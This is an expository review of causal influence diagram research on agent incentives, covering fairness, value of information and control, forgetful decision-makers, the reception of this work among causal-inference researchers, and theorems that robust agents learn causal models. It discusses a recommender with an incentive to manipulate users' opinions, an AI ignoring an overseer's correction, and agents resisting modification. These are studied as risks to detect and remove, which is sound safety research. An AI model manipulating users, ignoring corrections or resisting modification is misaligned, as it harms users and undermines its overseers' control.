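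The test uses the minimal reduction, which for a single decision is the diagram without the arrows from nonrequisite observations. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. The school carries information about the grade, so the reduction keeps the arrow from school to prediction, which leaves a directed path from race to the prediction. The reduction removes the arrow from gender because gender carries no information about the grade.

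Deleting several arrows at once could in principle remove information the decision-maker needs. For example, if two thermometers always agree, a decision-maker can ignore either one but not both. The graphical test classifies both as requisite because each has its own open path to the utility through the temperature. In general, if each of several observations is nonrequisite given all the others, the whole group is nonrequisite. Some optimal policy therefore uses only the requisite observations. If no path leads from X to any of them, an intervention on X cannot change that policy's decision, so the test is sound.

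The completeness proof adds a switch, X, to the coin game from the previous section. Let S be a fair coin with values +1 and −1, and let the utility be D × S. The decision-maker observes W = X × S. Normally X is 1, so copying W gives a utility of 1 every time. Setting X to 0 makes W zero, so the decision is independent of the coin and the utility averages 0. If the intervention never changed the decision, the average would still be 1, so every optimal policy must respond to X. Everitt and colleagues derive their completeness theorem for value of information from this construction.

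### Fairness

In 2017 Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard called counterfactual fairness. A policy meets it if changing a person's sensitive attribute, such as race, would not change the probability of any decision about them, given what the decision-maker observed. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute.

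The proof has to deal with policies that randomise, because such a policy can keep its probabilities equal while the decision about a particular person still changes. Everitt and colleagues replace it with a policy that always picks the first, in some fixed order, of the decisions the original might have made. The replacement is just as good and does not respond to the attribute.

Under an earlier graphical test from Kusner and colleagues, unfairness is possible only if the attribute is upstream of the decision. Both race and gender are upstream of the predicted grade, but the response-incentive test distinguishes between them because treating men and women differently does not improve the software's performance.

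Withholding the high school from the software removes the response incentive on race. But race then has potential value of information, which creates a new risk that software that later gained access to race, or to something correlated with it, could use it. When the school is an input, race adds no information beyond the school, but the prediction still responds to race, so a designer who checked only the value of information would miss the response incentive.

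Counterfactual fairness may also be too strict. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) describe an insurer that predicts accidents from people's addresses, which depend partly on race. The diagram admits a response incentive on race, but some would call an address a reasonable basis for a premium. On that view, whether race's influence on the prediction is unfair depends on the causal path it takes.

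Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, show that a path can seem fair and still carry discrimination. In one of their examples, reviewers value degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5 points, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians, and women make up 80% of the statisticians. A model trained to imitate the reviewers without access to gender gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, because more of the statisticians are women.

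They mainly study unfairness that appears in a model's predictions but not in its training labels. They measure the gap between two groups' averages in the labels and in the predictions, and call any increase in its size "introduced total variation". Suppose 80% of male and 20% of female applicants have mathematics degrees, the rest have statistics degrees, and 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass a hiring test. The pass rates of men and women then differ by 1.2 percentage points. A model that can predict only "pass" or "fail" and maximises its number of correct predictions will pass every mathematician and fail every statistician, which widens the gap to 60 points. A model that minimises squared error predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, so the gap stays at 1.2 points.

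A diagram allows introduced variation in every optimal predictor if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. If the best prediction is always the expected label, as it is under squared error, the attribute must also have potential value of information and not already be an input. Giving the model the attribute therefore removes the incentive.

In an example where this helps, a model predicts the result of a final music test from an earlier test that is biased against women. Men and women do equally well on the final test, but the best predictions under squared error differ by 4 points on average. Adding gender as an input lets the model correct for the bias, which removes the gap. The correction slightly lowers the predicted score of women who passed the first test, from 0.905 to 0.903. The corrected model also responds to gender, so it is counterfactually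 unfair. When the two standards disagree like this, a designer has to choose between them.

### What a decision-maker has reason to influence

Value of control, which Shachter defined in 1986, is the gain from being able to set a variable. Someone guessing an unseen coin toss wins half the time. If they could fix the coin to land heads, they would always win, so with a prize of 1 the control is worth 0.5. Formally, X has positive value of control if

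max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g],

where g is any replacement for the function that computes X from its parents and noise.

Before 2021, the known test required X to be upstream of a utility node. Everitt and colleagues require a path from X to the utility node to remain in the minimal reduction. This rules out gender in the university example, since its only path to accuracy runs through an observation that the software can ignore. To prove completeness when the path avoids the decision, they set X to 0 and make every later variable on the path copy it, so changing X to 1 raises utility by 1. When the path goes through the decision, they use the switch from the response-incentive proof, initially turned off.

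Value of control is a poor guide to behaviour because it ignores what the decision-maker can do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when no move could bring that about. The same problem arises with the recommendation algorithm, which selects posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts then influence those opinions, and clicks, the algorithm's utility, depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. Every variable other than the decision admits positive value of control, including the original opinions, which the algorithm cannot affect.

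The instrumental control incentive counts only influence that the decision can exert. Write X_d for the value X would take if the decision were d, and U_{X_d} for the utility if X took that value while the actual decision stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, in a situation where the decision-maker observes pa, if for some alternative d every optimal policy π* satisfies

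E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain control incentives by splitting the agent's decision into two copies, one of which acts only through a variable X. The agent has a control incentive on X if that copy's choice affects the agent's utility.

Suppose political posts agitate users and apolitical posts leave them calm. Agitated users click on 60% of political posts and calm users on 40%, while both click on 30% of apolitical posts. The algorithm gets the most clicks by showing political posts, which agitated users click on 60% of the time. If it showed political posts but users stayed as calm as apolitical posts would have left them, the click rate would be 40%. A third of the clicks therefore depend on the change in users' opinions, so the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

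A diagram admits this incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X_d does not change the utility. If there is a path, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0. The proof is short, so most of the contribution is the definition.

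Only the influenced opinions and the clicks are on such a path. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. This removes the path through influenced opinions, and the algorithm is still rewarded for showing posts the user would like. The prediction must exclude the effect of earlier posts, which might be done by training the model on users who each saw a single post. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

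### From the first preprint to the thesis

The concepts changed between versions. A 2019 preprint by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues defined observation incentives and intervention incentives, which are other names for positive value of information and positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that these concepts exaggerate what shapes a policy, since they include information the agent cannot get and events it cannot cause. They introduced response incentives and control incentives. The 2021 paper combined the two preprints and renamed the latter "instrumental control incentives".

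The doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) includes a longer version, then in review. This version extends the tests to sets of variables and moves value of control to an appendix. It also adds the impact incentive, which is present when every optimal policy shifts a variable away from its value under some baseline policy, whether or not the shift is useful. A diagram admits an impact incentive if both the variable and some utility node are downstream of the decision. The concept covers side effects, such as a recommender changing users' opinions when this does not increase its utility.

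The thesis also connects the work to earlier definitions of intention. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, an agent intends to influence X if some worse policy would have done as well as the chosen one, had the chosen policy's effect on X been guaranteed anyway. In the example above, users who were agitated anyway would click on only 30% of apolitical posts, half the rate for political posts, so the algorithm does not intend to change users' opinions, even though it has an instrumental control incentive on them. If agitated users clicked on 65% of apolitical posts, the algorithm would intend to change opinions. Carey shows that intention and the instrumental control incentive nevertheless have the same graphical criterion, because a diagram does not include the numbers that distinguish them.

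When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on its policy at another. For example, if a combination lock with two dials opens at 9–9, the agent has an incentive to control the second dial only if the first is at 9. Carey therefore also defines four versions of the incentive, according to which policies count. The single-decision test can rule out all four when the other decisions are treated as chance events.

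### What the tests cannot establish

The tests require a known graph in which every arrow is causal. Heckerman and Shachter's causal influence diagrams met a weaker condition, which allowed arrows unaffected by the decision to be non-causal. Everitt and colleagues show that this condition is not enough, because two diagrams can assign the same probabilities under every policy and still imply different incentives. For example, if X always copies the decision and the utility depends on X, redrawing the utility as depending directly on the decision keeps all the probabilities the same but removes the path through X.

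Even with an accurate causal graph, whether the test finds an incentive can depend on what counts as the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, which estimates the expected reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an action affects the next state, which in turn affects the reward. If the whole system is the agent, there is an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If the agent is only the component that maximises the estimate, its utility depends on the current state and the action, so the incentive disappears. The machine behaves the same under both descriptions and could do the same harm. This is a serious problem for certifying a system as safe from its diagram, and Carey leaves it to further research.

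Even when a diagram admits an incentive, there may be none in practice, and the tests do not measure an incentive's strength. To check how often introduced variation arises, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that passed the general test and 1,000 that passed the stricter one. Introduced variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the first group, which was scored on correct answers, and in 16% of the second, which was scored with a loss such as squared error. Random models may not resemble real ones, but the figures suggest that a positive test is little more than a reason to investigate, whereas a negative one rules the incentive out.

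### Reception in causal inference and algorithmic fairness

None of this work appeared in a venue devoted to causal inference or decision analysis. The 2020 preprint was presented at a workshop on AI safety, and the 2021 and 2022 papers both appeared at the same general AI conference.

The paper by Ashurst and colleagues is the clearest use of the ideas in algorithmic fairness. It builds one of its main theorems on the value-of-information test and analyses incentives in the same way. However, it doesn't count as adoption by outside researchers, because Carey and Everitt are two of its four authors, and the 2021 paper thanks the other two, Carolyn Ashurst and Silvia Chiappa, for feedback. Chiappa had already published on path-specific fairness in 2019, so the work did interest an established fairness researcher.

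On intention, the safety researchers were mainly the ones influenced. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues defined intention using influence diagrams in 2015, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also predates the instrumental control incentive. Ward and colleagues, who also work on manipulation by AI systems, proved the graphical criterion for intention in 2024. Definitions of harm developed alongside the incentive concepts. Carey cites two accounts of counterfactual harm, by Mueller and Pearl and by Richens and colleagues, as existing ways to describe safe behaviour directly. Richens is in the same working group as Everitt and Carey.

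Carey's review of later work lists no uses of the response or instrumental control incentive outside AI safety and fairness. Much of the work it covers is by people close to the project. Langlois and Everitt studied whether agents resist modification, and Farquhar and colleagues developed a general way to remove unwanted control incentives. Carey's acknowledgements list Farquhar, Langlois and Ashurst as collaborators. Carey may have missed uses in more distant fields.

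Everitt and colleagues did not expect much interest from mechanism design, although this branch of game theory studies how to choose rules and objectives so that self-interested agents behave well. Its central difficulty is that agents have private information and preferences, whereas a designer of AI systems chooses the agent's objective and needs to know what that objective will cause the agent to do.

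## Decision problems with forgotten information, and the response of causal inference researchers

The completeness theorem for several decisions covers only soluble diagrams, where the decision-maker remembers enough to optimise one decision at a time. Many decision-makers remember less. Nilsson and Lauritzen's pig breeder kept no records, and company departments often act on information they never share. Such cases also matter for AI safety. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans) considers an AI system that may receive a corrective instruction from a human overseer. If the diagram shows that no observation carrying the instruction can have value to the system, some optimal policy ignores the instruction. Checking this for a system with limited memory requires a test that works on insoluble diagrams.

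Causal inference researchers had already produced one. In *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, Lee and Bareinboim (2020) were working on the different problem of how an agent that learns by experiment should choose which variables to control and which to observe first.

### Choosing what to control and what to observe

In an ordinary influence diagram, the analyst chooses in advance which variables are decisions. Lee and Bareinboim make this choice part of the problem. A mixed policy scope is a list of pairs (X, C_X), where X is a variable the agent sets and C_X is the set of variables it observes before setting X. Any variable not on the list keeps its natural mechanism. The only restriction is that the resulting graph has no cycles.

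Lee and Bareinboim's opening example shows that it can be a mistake for an agent to control and observe everything it can. The agent may set X₁, X₂ or both, and may observe C. Every variable is 0 or 1. If the agent doesn't set X₁, X₁ copies C with a 20% chance of error. If the agent doesn't set X₂, X₂ equals a hidden fair coin when X₁ and C agree, and the opposite of the coin when they disagree. The reward is 1 if C is 1 or X₂ matches the coin, and 0 otherwise.

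An agent that sets both variables cannot see the hidden coin, so its X₂ matches the coin only half the time and its average reward is 0.75. Doing nothing would earn 0.9. The best policy is to set X₁ equal to C and leave X₂ alone, since X₂ then always matches the coin and the reward is 1. The natural mechanism of X₂ carries information that the agent cannot get in any other way, and the agent loses that information if it sets X₂ itself.

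This small graph has 15 possible scopes. Seven have no superfluous actions or observations, and only two of those can be the best choice. In a simulation on the same graph with different mechanisms, an agent that always set both variables never found an optimal policy in 10,000 rounds. Agents that tried only the seven scopes, or only the two, found an optimal policy sooner than an agent that tried all 15.

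### Priority for the single-decision theorem

Lee and Bareinboim's first theorem is a test for superfluous actions and observations. A scope passes if every variable the agent sets is upstream of the reward Y and every observation C in C_X satisfies

C not ⊥ Y | C_X \ {C}, in the graph without X.

When there is only one decision, this is the familiar test for requisite observations. The completeness proof uses the same exclusive-or trick as the proof by Everitt and colleagues.

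The safety researchers stated the criterion first. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues gave it as an "if and only if" in February 2019, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). Lee and Bareinboim date the first version of their technical report to June 2020, sixteen months later. They knew of the earlier work by the time they published, because they cite that preprint and the one by Carey and colleagues in a footnote. They say there only that the two preprints "used" the condition for single decisions, and do not mention a completeness proof. Everitt and colleagues mention the independent proof and refer readers to Lee and Bareinboim's second theorem for problems with several decisions.

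The footnote is a citation by outsiders, the second of the four levels of acceptance, but it does not show that Lee and Bareinboim used the earlier proof.

When there are several decisions, Lee and Bareinboim's first theorem answers a weaker question than value of information does. It compares a policy with a copy in which one decision no longer uses an observation and everything else stays the same. But an agent that lost an observation could also change its other decisions to compensate. Lee and Bareinboim needed a second criterion to determine whether an observation matters to an agent that does its best without it.

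### What a forgetful decision-maker can ignore

Lee and Bareinboim note that one can treat each decision as a separate agent. A forgetful decision-maker is then like a team whose members share a goal but observe different things. Two facts about such teams let the second criterion discard observations that the ordinary test keeps.

The team never needs to randomise, because some optimal policy is always deterministic. Under such a policy, the observations a decision is based on determine the decision. Whenever the test conditions on a set of variables, it can therefore add every decision whose observations are all in the set, and repeat until no more can be added. Lee and Bareinboim write the enlarged set as ⌈Z⌉. This corrects the ordinary test's mistake about the player who wins by choosing the same number twice, because the first choice is based on no observations and so is a known constant.

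The team also gains nothing from shared information that has no bearing on the reward. Suppose two people both see an irrelevant coin toss and coordinate their choices on it, averaging 6 after heads and 8 after tails. Overall they average 7. They could get 8 by always acting as if the coin had landed tails. In general,

Σ_c p(c) E[Y | c] ≤ max_c E[Y | c],

so the team can fix the coin at its best value and stop looking at it.

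Fixing one variable can make it possible to fix another. One of Lee and Bareinboim's examples has two decisions and three observations. Ann sees a coin and makes a choice. Bob then sees a market report and hears a rumour, which depends on the report, the coin and Ann's choice. The reward depends on both choices and is related to the report, but the coin affects it only through those choices. Neither person's best rule can be found without knowing the other's, so the diagram is insoluble.

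The ordinary test keeps all three observations, because the rumour tells Bob something about Ann's choice and the coin helps Ann predict the rumour. But Ann and Bob can fix the coin at its best value, which makes Ann's choice a constant. For each possible report, Bob can then act as if he had heard the rumour that leads to the best result, so the only observation needed is Bob's observation of the report. In a larger example with four decisions, the same reasoning cuts the number of observation arrows from ten to four.

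### The factorisation condition

Fixing a variable is not always safe, since the variable may contain information about the reward. Lee and Bareinboim's lemma gives conditions under which it is. Let X′ be the decisions under study, Z the observations to discard and C′ the observations to keep. As in the definition of solubility, each decision has an extra parent, π, that represents the choice of decision rule. The lemma requires an ordering of all these variables that meets three requirements, which Carey, Lee and Evans call LB-factorizability after its inventors:

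1. Y ⊥ π_X′ | ⌈X′ ∪ C′⌉. Someone who knows the decisions and the kept observations learns nothing more about the reward from hearing which rules produced the decisions.
2. Each kept observation is independent of the rules for earlier decisions and of earlier discarded observations, given the decisions and kept observations that precede it. It must also be independent of any hidden variables that enter the calculation.
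3. Each decision comes after its parents and before its descendants.

If the ordering exists, the expected reward splits into two parts. Leaving out the hidden variables, it is

E[Y] = Σ y · P(y, c′ | do(x′)) · w(x′, c′),

where the sum runs over y, c′ and x′, and

w(x′, c′) = Σ_z ∏ P(z | earlier variables) ∏ π(x | observations for x).

The discarded observations appear only in w, which describes how the team arrives at its decisions. Under the second theorem, the team can discard all of Z without losing any expected reward if each decision-maker could fill in the missing observations from the kept ones, by working out known decisions and fixing variables as Ann and Bob did.

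The criterion is sound, but Lee and Bareinboim did not prove that it is complete. A NeurIPS referee for *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020) pointed out that the enlarged set ⌈Z⌉ accounts for inferences from observations to decisions, but not for inferences from a decision back to what its maker must have seen, which are sometimes possible. The test therefore misses the resulting independences, and the referee did not know whether they affected the conclusions.

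### Writing oneself a note

Four years later, Lee took up the completeness question with Carey, a safety researcher, and Robin Evans, a statistician at Oxford. They began with a small diagram that no existing theorem covered. Z is a fair coin. The agent observes Z before making the first decision, X. When it makes the second decision, X′, it observes X but not Z. The reward is 1 if X′ = Z and 0 otherwise.

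X is like a note that someone writes to themselves before forgetting how the coin landed. If they can read the note later, they write down the result, repeat it, and earn 1 every time. If they cannot read it, they have to guess, and no policy averages more than 0.5. Being able to read the note is therefore worth 0.5.

The theorem of van Merwijk and colleagues does not apply here, because the diagram is insoluble and the remembered variable is a decision. Lee and Bareinboim's criterion does not settle the matter either, because its first requirement fails. Suppose we know that the second answer was "heads". If we then learn that the rule was "repeat the note" rather than "say the opposite of the note", we learn something about the note and so about the coin. In the diagram, the open path is π_X′ → X′ ← X ← Z → Y. Unlike the first choice in the same-number game, the note is based on something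 the decision-maker later forgets.

Carey, Lee and Evans generalise the example. Their Theorem 8 has three assumptions:

1. Every decision is upstream of the reward.
2. Every observation passes the ordinary test.
3. The first requirement fails for every observation, even with the largest relevant conditioning set. That set contains all the other observations and decisions, except that if the observation being tested is itself a decision, it leaves out whatever only that decision was based on.

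Under these assumptions, every observation in the diagram is valuable in some model. A test that uses only the arrows therefore cannot rule out the value of any observation in such a diagram, so Lee and Bareinboim's criterion needs its first requirement.

The third assumption covers every observation, not just the one of interest. The proof, like the one for soluble diagrams, has to give later decision-makers a reason to cooperate, which it can do only if their observations are valuable too.

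### Keeping the answer from leaking

The older constructions fail on insoluble diagrams because an intermediate decision-maker can work out the answer and pass it on. In the referee's game with two coins, X and Q, the player needs both X and the announcement to name Q. But if an assistant also has both and can send the player one bit, the assistant can work out Q and send it, so the player no longer needs to see X.

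Carey, Lee and Evans get around this by letting the assistant send less information than it sees. Their smallest version can be described with two boxes, each containing a random bit. A coin flip picks a box, and the assistant sees the result of the flip and the bit in that box, but can send the player only one bit. The player then names a box and states its contents, and wins 1 if the statement is correct.

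A player who sees the coin always wins, because the assistant sends the contents of the chosen box and the player already knows which box it is. If the player doesn't see the coin, the message would have to convey both the box and its contents. There are four equally likely combinations, and a one-bit message can guarantee a win in only two of them. In the other two, the pair can at best guess about the unopened box, and the guess is right half the time. The player averages 0.75, so seeing the coin is worth 0.25.

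A long path with several colliders needs a chain of such puzzles, in which each random string has one bit for every possible value of the string before it. A string of k bits is therefore followed by one of 2^k bits, then one of 2^(2^k) bits. Nobody would meet a decision problem like this in practice, but the proof requires only that one exists.

### The part that remained open

Theorem 8 does not show that Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is complete. The second and third requirements might be stricter than necessary, and so might the further condition in the second theorem. The third requirement is easy to meet on its own, since every graph without cycles has a suitable ordering, but it is hard to meet together with the second.

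Carey, Lee and Evans could still find the paths along which information and control would have to travel in these cases, but they could not always use those paths to build a model in which the observation had value. In one diagram they succeeded by adding noise, so that another variable was only an imperfect copy of the observation. The best expected reward was then 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it. Adding two more decisions to the diagram removed this advantage. The new decision-makers could encode the observation in whether their two choices agreed, and the decision-maker who was supposed to need the observation could read it from those choices. The best expected reward was then 11 with or without the observation.

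This failure does not show that the observation is worthless in every model with that diagram, so it does not refute completeness. Carey, Lee and Evans thought that a proof of completeness would need new ideas, and as of 2024 no one had proved or refuted it.

### Who built on which results

The 2024 paper is the closest cooperation between the two groups. It does not count as outside uptake because Carey took part, but it shows some interest from causal inference researchers. Lee, who helped to devise the criterion, thought its completeness worth investigating and did so with constructions adapted from Everitt's and van Merwijk's. Causal inference also influenced the safety research, since Carey was extending a criterion from that field.

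Lee and Bareinboim's own paper appeared at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a general machine-learning conference, so its acceptance alone is weak evidence of how causal inference researchers received it. One referee, who was not a specialist, could not understand the second theorem and expected the paper to have little short-term effect on practice. Another thought it was well written for readers who work on causality but probably unclear to most of the conference's audience. The meta-review described it as a welcome addition to the growing literature on "structural bandits", where an agent uses a known causal graph to decide which experiments are worth trying. The paper therefore had a ready audience of people designing algorithms that could use its results.

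*Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (Arsenyan, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) comes from researchers at ENSAE in Paris and at Huawei, and its examples include investment portfolios and neural network design. Bayesian optimisation is a way of finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. The paper's algorithm uses the definitions of Lee and Bareinboim. It first computes the possibly optimal scopes, those that are strictly best in at least one model with the given graph. It then learns from experience which scope to use, and runs a separate optimiser within each one.

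They also give an example where the choice of scope matters a lot. The best policy they describe sets one variable in response to the context and earns 1/3 on average. Any policy that ignores the context earns less than 1/4. A policy that uses the context but controls both available variables earns 0, for the same reason as in Lee and Bareinboim's opening example. More trials would not help a method restricted to the wrong scope. However, finding the possibly optimal scopes takes a brute-force search that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

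This is full outside uptake, because researchers with no apparent connection to Lee and Bareinboim used the theory in a new method. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) also cites the 2020 paper, discussing it as an extension of Lee and Bareinboim's earlier work on where to intervene.

The safety researchers' theorems have a much smaller place in this literature. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) surveys how agents can use causal knowledge to learn good policies. One section covers where an agent should intervene and which variables it should observe, which is where the two groups' work overlaps. The introduction cites Shachter, Lauritzen and Nilsson, and Koller and Milch for planning with influence diagrams. It also lists 17 papers on causal reinforcement learning, including Lee and Bareinboim's. None of these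 works is by the safety researchers, and the survey's full reference list appears to have no entry with Everitt, Carey, van Merwijk, Hammond or Richens as first author.

Lee and Bareinboim already knew of the safety work that the survey omits. They had cited two of the preprints in 2020, and Lee had since written a paper with Carey. The safety versions were probably left out because the survey's three authors had all worked on the independent proofs of the single-decision theorem and could cite those instead. Their version also allows for hidden common causes from the start, which suits readers who work with observational data, although one can add such causes to an influence diagram as unobserved chance nodes.

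The survey gives one prominent group's account of the field, and other causal inference researchers may see things differently. But its authors were unusually well placed to take up the safety work, because they knew it, worked on the same problem and had collaborated with one of the people behind it. If they could write a long introduction to the subject without it, parallel discovery probably reduced the safety researchers' influence by giving causal inference its own source for the theorem it was most likely to borrow.

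## Why robust agents must have learned a causal model

The theorems about information and incentives predict an agent's behaviour from a known causal diagram. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead recover the diagram from the agent's behaviour. They prove that any agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

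People often cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem as proof that a good controller of a system must contain a model of it. As Richens and Everitt point out, the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be a constant. In 2018 Pearl argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. But machine-learning systems with no explicit causal model later adapted to many new tasks, so it was unclear whether they needed one.

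### The theorem

Richens and Everitt model the decision task as a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility, and a distribution shift (a change in the environment) as an intervention on the chance variables. They use local interventions, which transform a variable's value independently of other variables, for example by fixing it, adding 3 to it or flipping it from 0 to 1. They also allow mixtures, which choose among local interventions at random with fixed probabilities. The agent receives a description of the shift and returns a policy. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the policy's expected utility.

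There are two main assumptions:

1. The task is unmediated, meaning that the decision does not influence any variable that in turn influences the utility. Classifying images and placing bets usually qualify. Driving a car does not, because the car's movements change the traffic.
2. No single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore all shifts.

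Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that for almost all diagrams, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine both the causal graph and the joint probability distribution over every variable upstream of the utility. "Almost all" excludes only models with exact numerical coincidences, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the agent's utility but never its average. Extracting the model requires knowing the utility function and a list of the variables that includes all common causes.

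Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. If an agent's regret never exceeds δ, one can recover an approximate causal model whose probabilities are off by at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly for small δ. Theorem 3 is the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Learning to cope with these shifts and learning the causal model are therefore equivalent in terms of information.

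### Reading a probability off a bet

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether X will be 0 or 1 and wins 1 if it is right. An observer wants to find p, the probability that X is 1. The observer announces that with probability q nature will take its course, and that otherwise someone will set X to 0. X is then 1 with probability qp, so the agent should bet on 1 if qp is above one half and on 0 if it is below. The best bet switches at

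q = 1/(2p).

If the observer tries different values of q and finds that the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. If p were below one half, the agent would bet on 0 at every q, and the observer would have to mix in an intervention that sets X to 1 instead. The second assumption guarantees that some intervention will make the agent switch.

Now suppose that another variable, Y, may influence X. The observer repeats the procedure with Y fixed at 0 and finds a switch at 0.625, so X is 1 with probability 0.8. With Y fixed at 1, the switch is at 0.833, so the probability is 0.6. Changing Y changes the probability, so Y is a cause of X. The observer then leaves Y alone and finds a switch at 0.676, which means that X is 1 with probability 0.74. If r is the probability that Y is 1, then 0.6r + 0.8(1 − r) = 0.74, so r = 0.3. The observer has learned how often Y is 1 and how Y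 affects X from the agent's bets on X alone.

The general proof repeats these steps. To find a variable's direct causes, the observer fixes all the other variables and changes them one at a time. The observer starts with the variables in the utility function and works upstream, so each new equation has only one unknown. For variables that matter only because they affect what the agent sees, the observer hides all but one of the agent's inputs and applies the same method.

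An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. In the betting example, an agent with regret of at most δ switches somewhere between (1 − δ)/(2p) and (1 + δ)/(2p). If δ is 0.05, a switch at 0.625 shows only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. Because of such errors, the procedure can miss a weak causal link, but it never adds a link that does not exist.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right causal structure about 90% of the time. They suggest it could be used in medicine when doctors can treat two diseases but cannot observe them directly. Changes in how a doctor prescribes pain relief after one disease is cured could show whether that disease causes the other.

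### Its relation to earlier causal theorems

Causal inference already had a theory of transportability, which determines when findings from one population apply to another. The theory covers only assumptions that can be expressed as a causal graph, so it could not settle whether agents need causal models. A neural network might generalise using other assumptions. Richens and Everitt place no restriction on how the agent arrives at its policies.

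Richens and Everitt also compare their result with the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. They show that optimal decisions under interventions almost always are enough, which is surprising because each decision depends only on how one quantity, the expected utility, responds to the intervention.

One consequence is that ordinary supervised learning cannot guarantee low regret under all shifts in features and labels unless its data or further assumptions settle the causal direction between them. With enough labelled examples, a classifier can learn the joint distribution of features and labels, but that distribution generally does not reveal which causes which.

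### How much the agent has to be able to do

No real agent can cope with every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that this set of interventions is large, and expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal a less complete model. That is plausible, but their theorem does not establish which part of the model would remain.

The agent also learns about each shift in an unrealistic way. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas this one receives the intervention as an input from outside the modelled world. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, because an agent that can adapt without being told about the shift can ignore that information when it is given.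 The harder task therefore requires any knowledge that the easier one does. This answers the objection to the claim that a causal model is necessary, although few existing agents may meet the theorem's conditions.

The post also disputes Richens and Everitt's treatment of hiding the agent's inputs as a local intervention. Fixing an observed variable at a constant would hide it from the agent but also change everything else downstream of it. If the post is right, the proof still works, but it needs the additional assumption that the agent is robust to missing inputs.

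### A model in the policy or a model in the mind

A more basic objection is to the term "world model". The post argues that whether an agent has one depends on its internal structure, specifically on whether it has a component that it consults to predict the world. The theorem is only about behaviour. An agent could play the betting game by looking up the right bet for each value of q in a long table. The table would contain enough information to work out p, but the agent would never represent p or calculate anything from it.

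Richens and Everitt claim only that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is true of the table. The 2025 extension by Richens and others states more explicitly that the result shows a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. An engineer therefore cannot use the theorem to locate the model inside a neural network, but can use it to extract the model by querying the agent's policy, even if the network's internals are inaccessible.

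### Agents that change their environment

Richens and Everitt expected their result to hold without the unmediated assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved it for agents whose actions affect the environment.

Their earlier short paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), illustrates this with a similar bet. The agent's decision influences X, X may influence Y, and the agent bets on Y. The observer sets X to 0, which cuts off the decision's influence, and then looks for the switch as before. The switch comes at 5/7, so Y is 0 with probability 0.7. When X is set to 1, that probability is 0.1, so X is a cause of Y.

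This version requires optimal policies and an observer who already knows which variables the decision directly affects. It does not recover how those variables respond to the decision. In a second example, two agents have the same utility function. The observer can recover the causal model from one robust agent's policy and use it to calculate the best policy for the other.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

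Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence.

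Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. One can then extract an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best agent on goals up to depth 101, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. For goals up to depth 10,001, it is within 0.01. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

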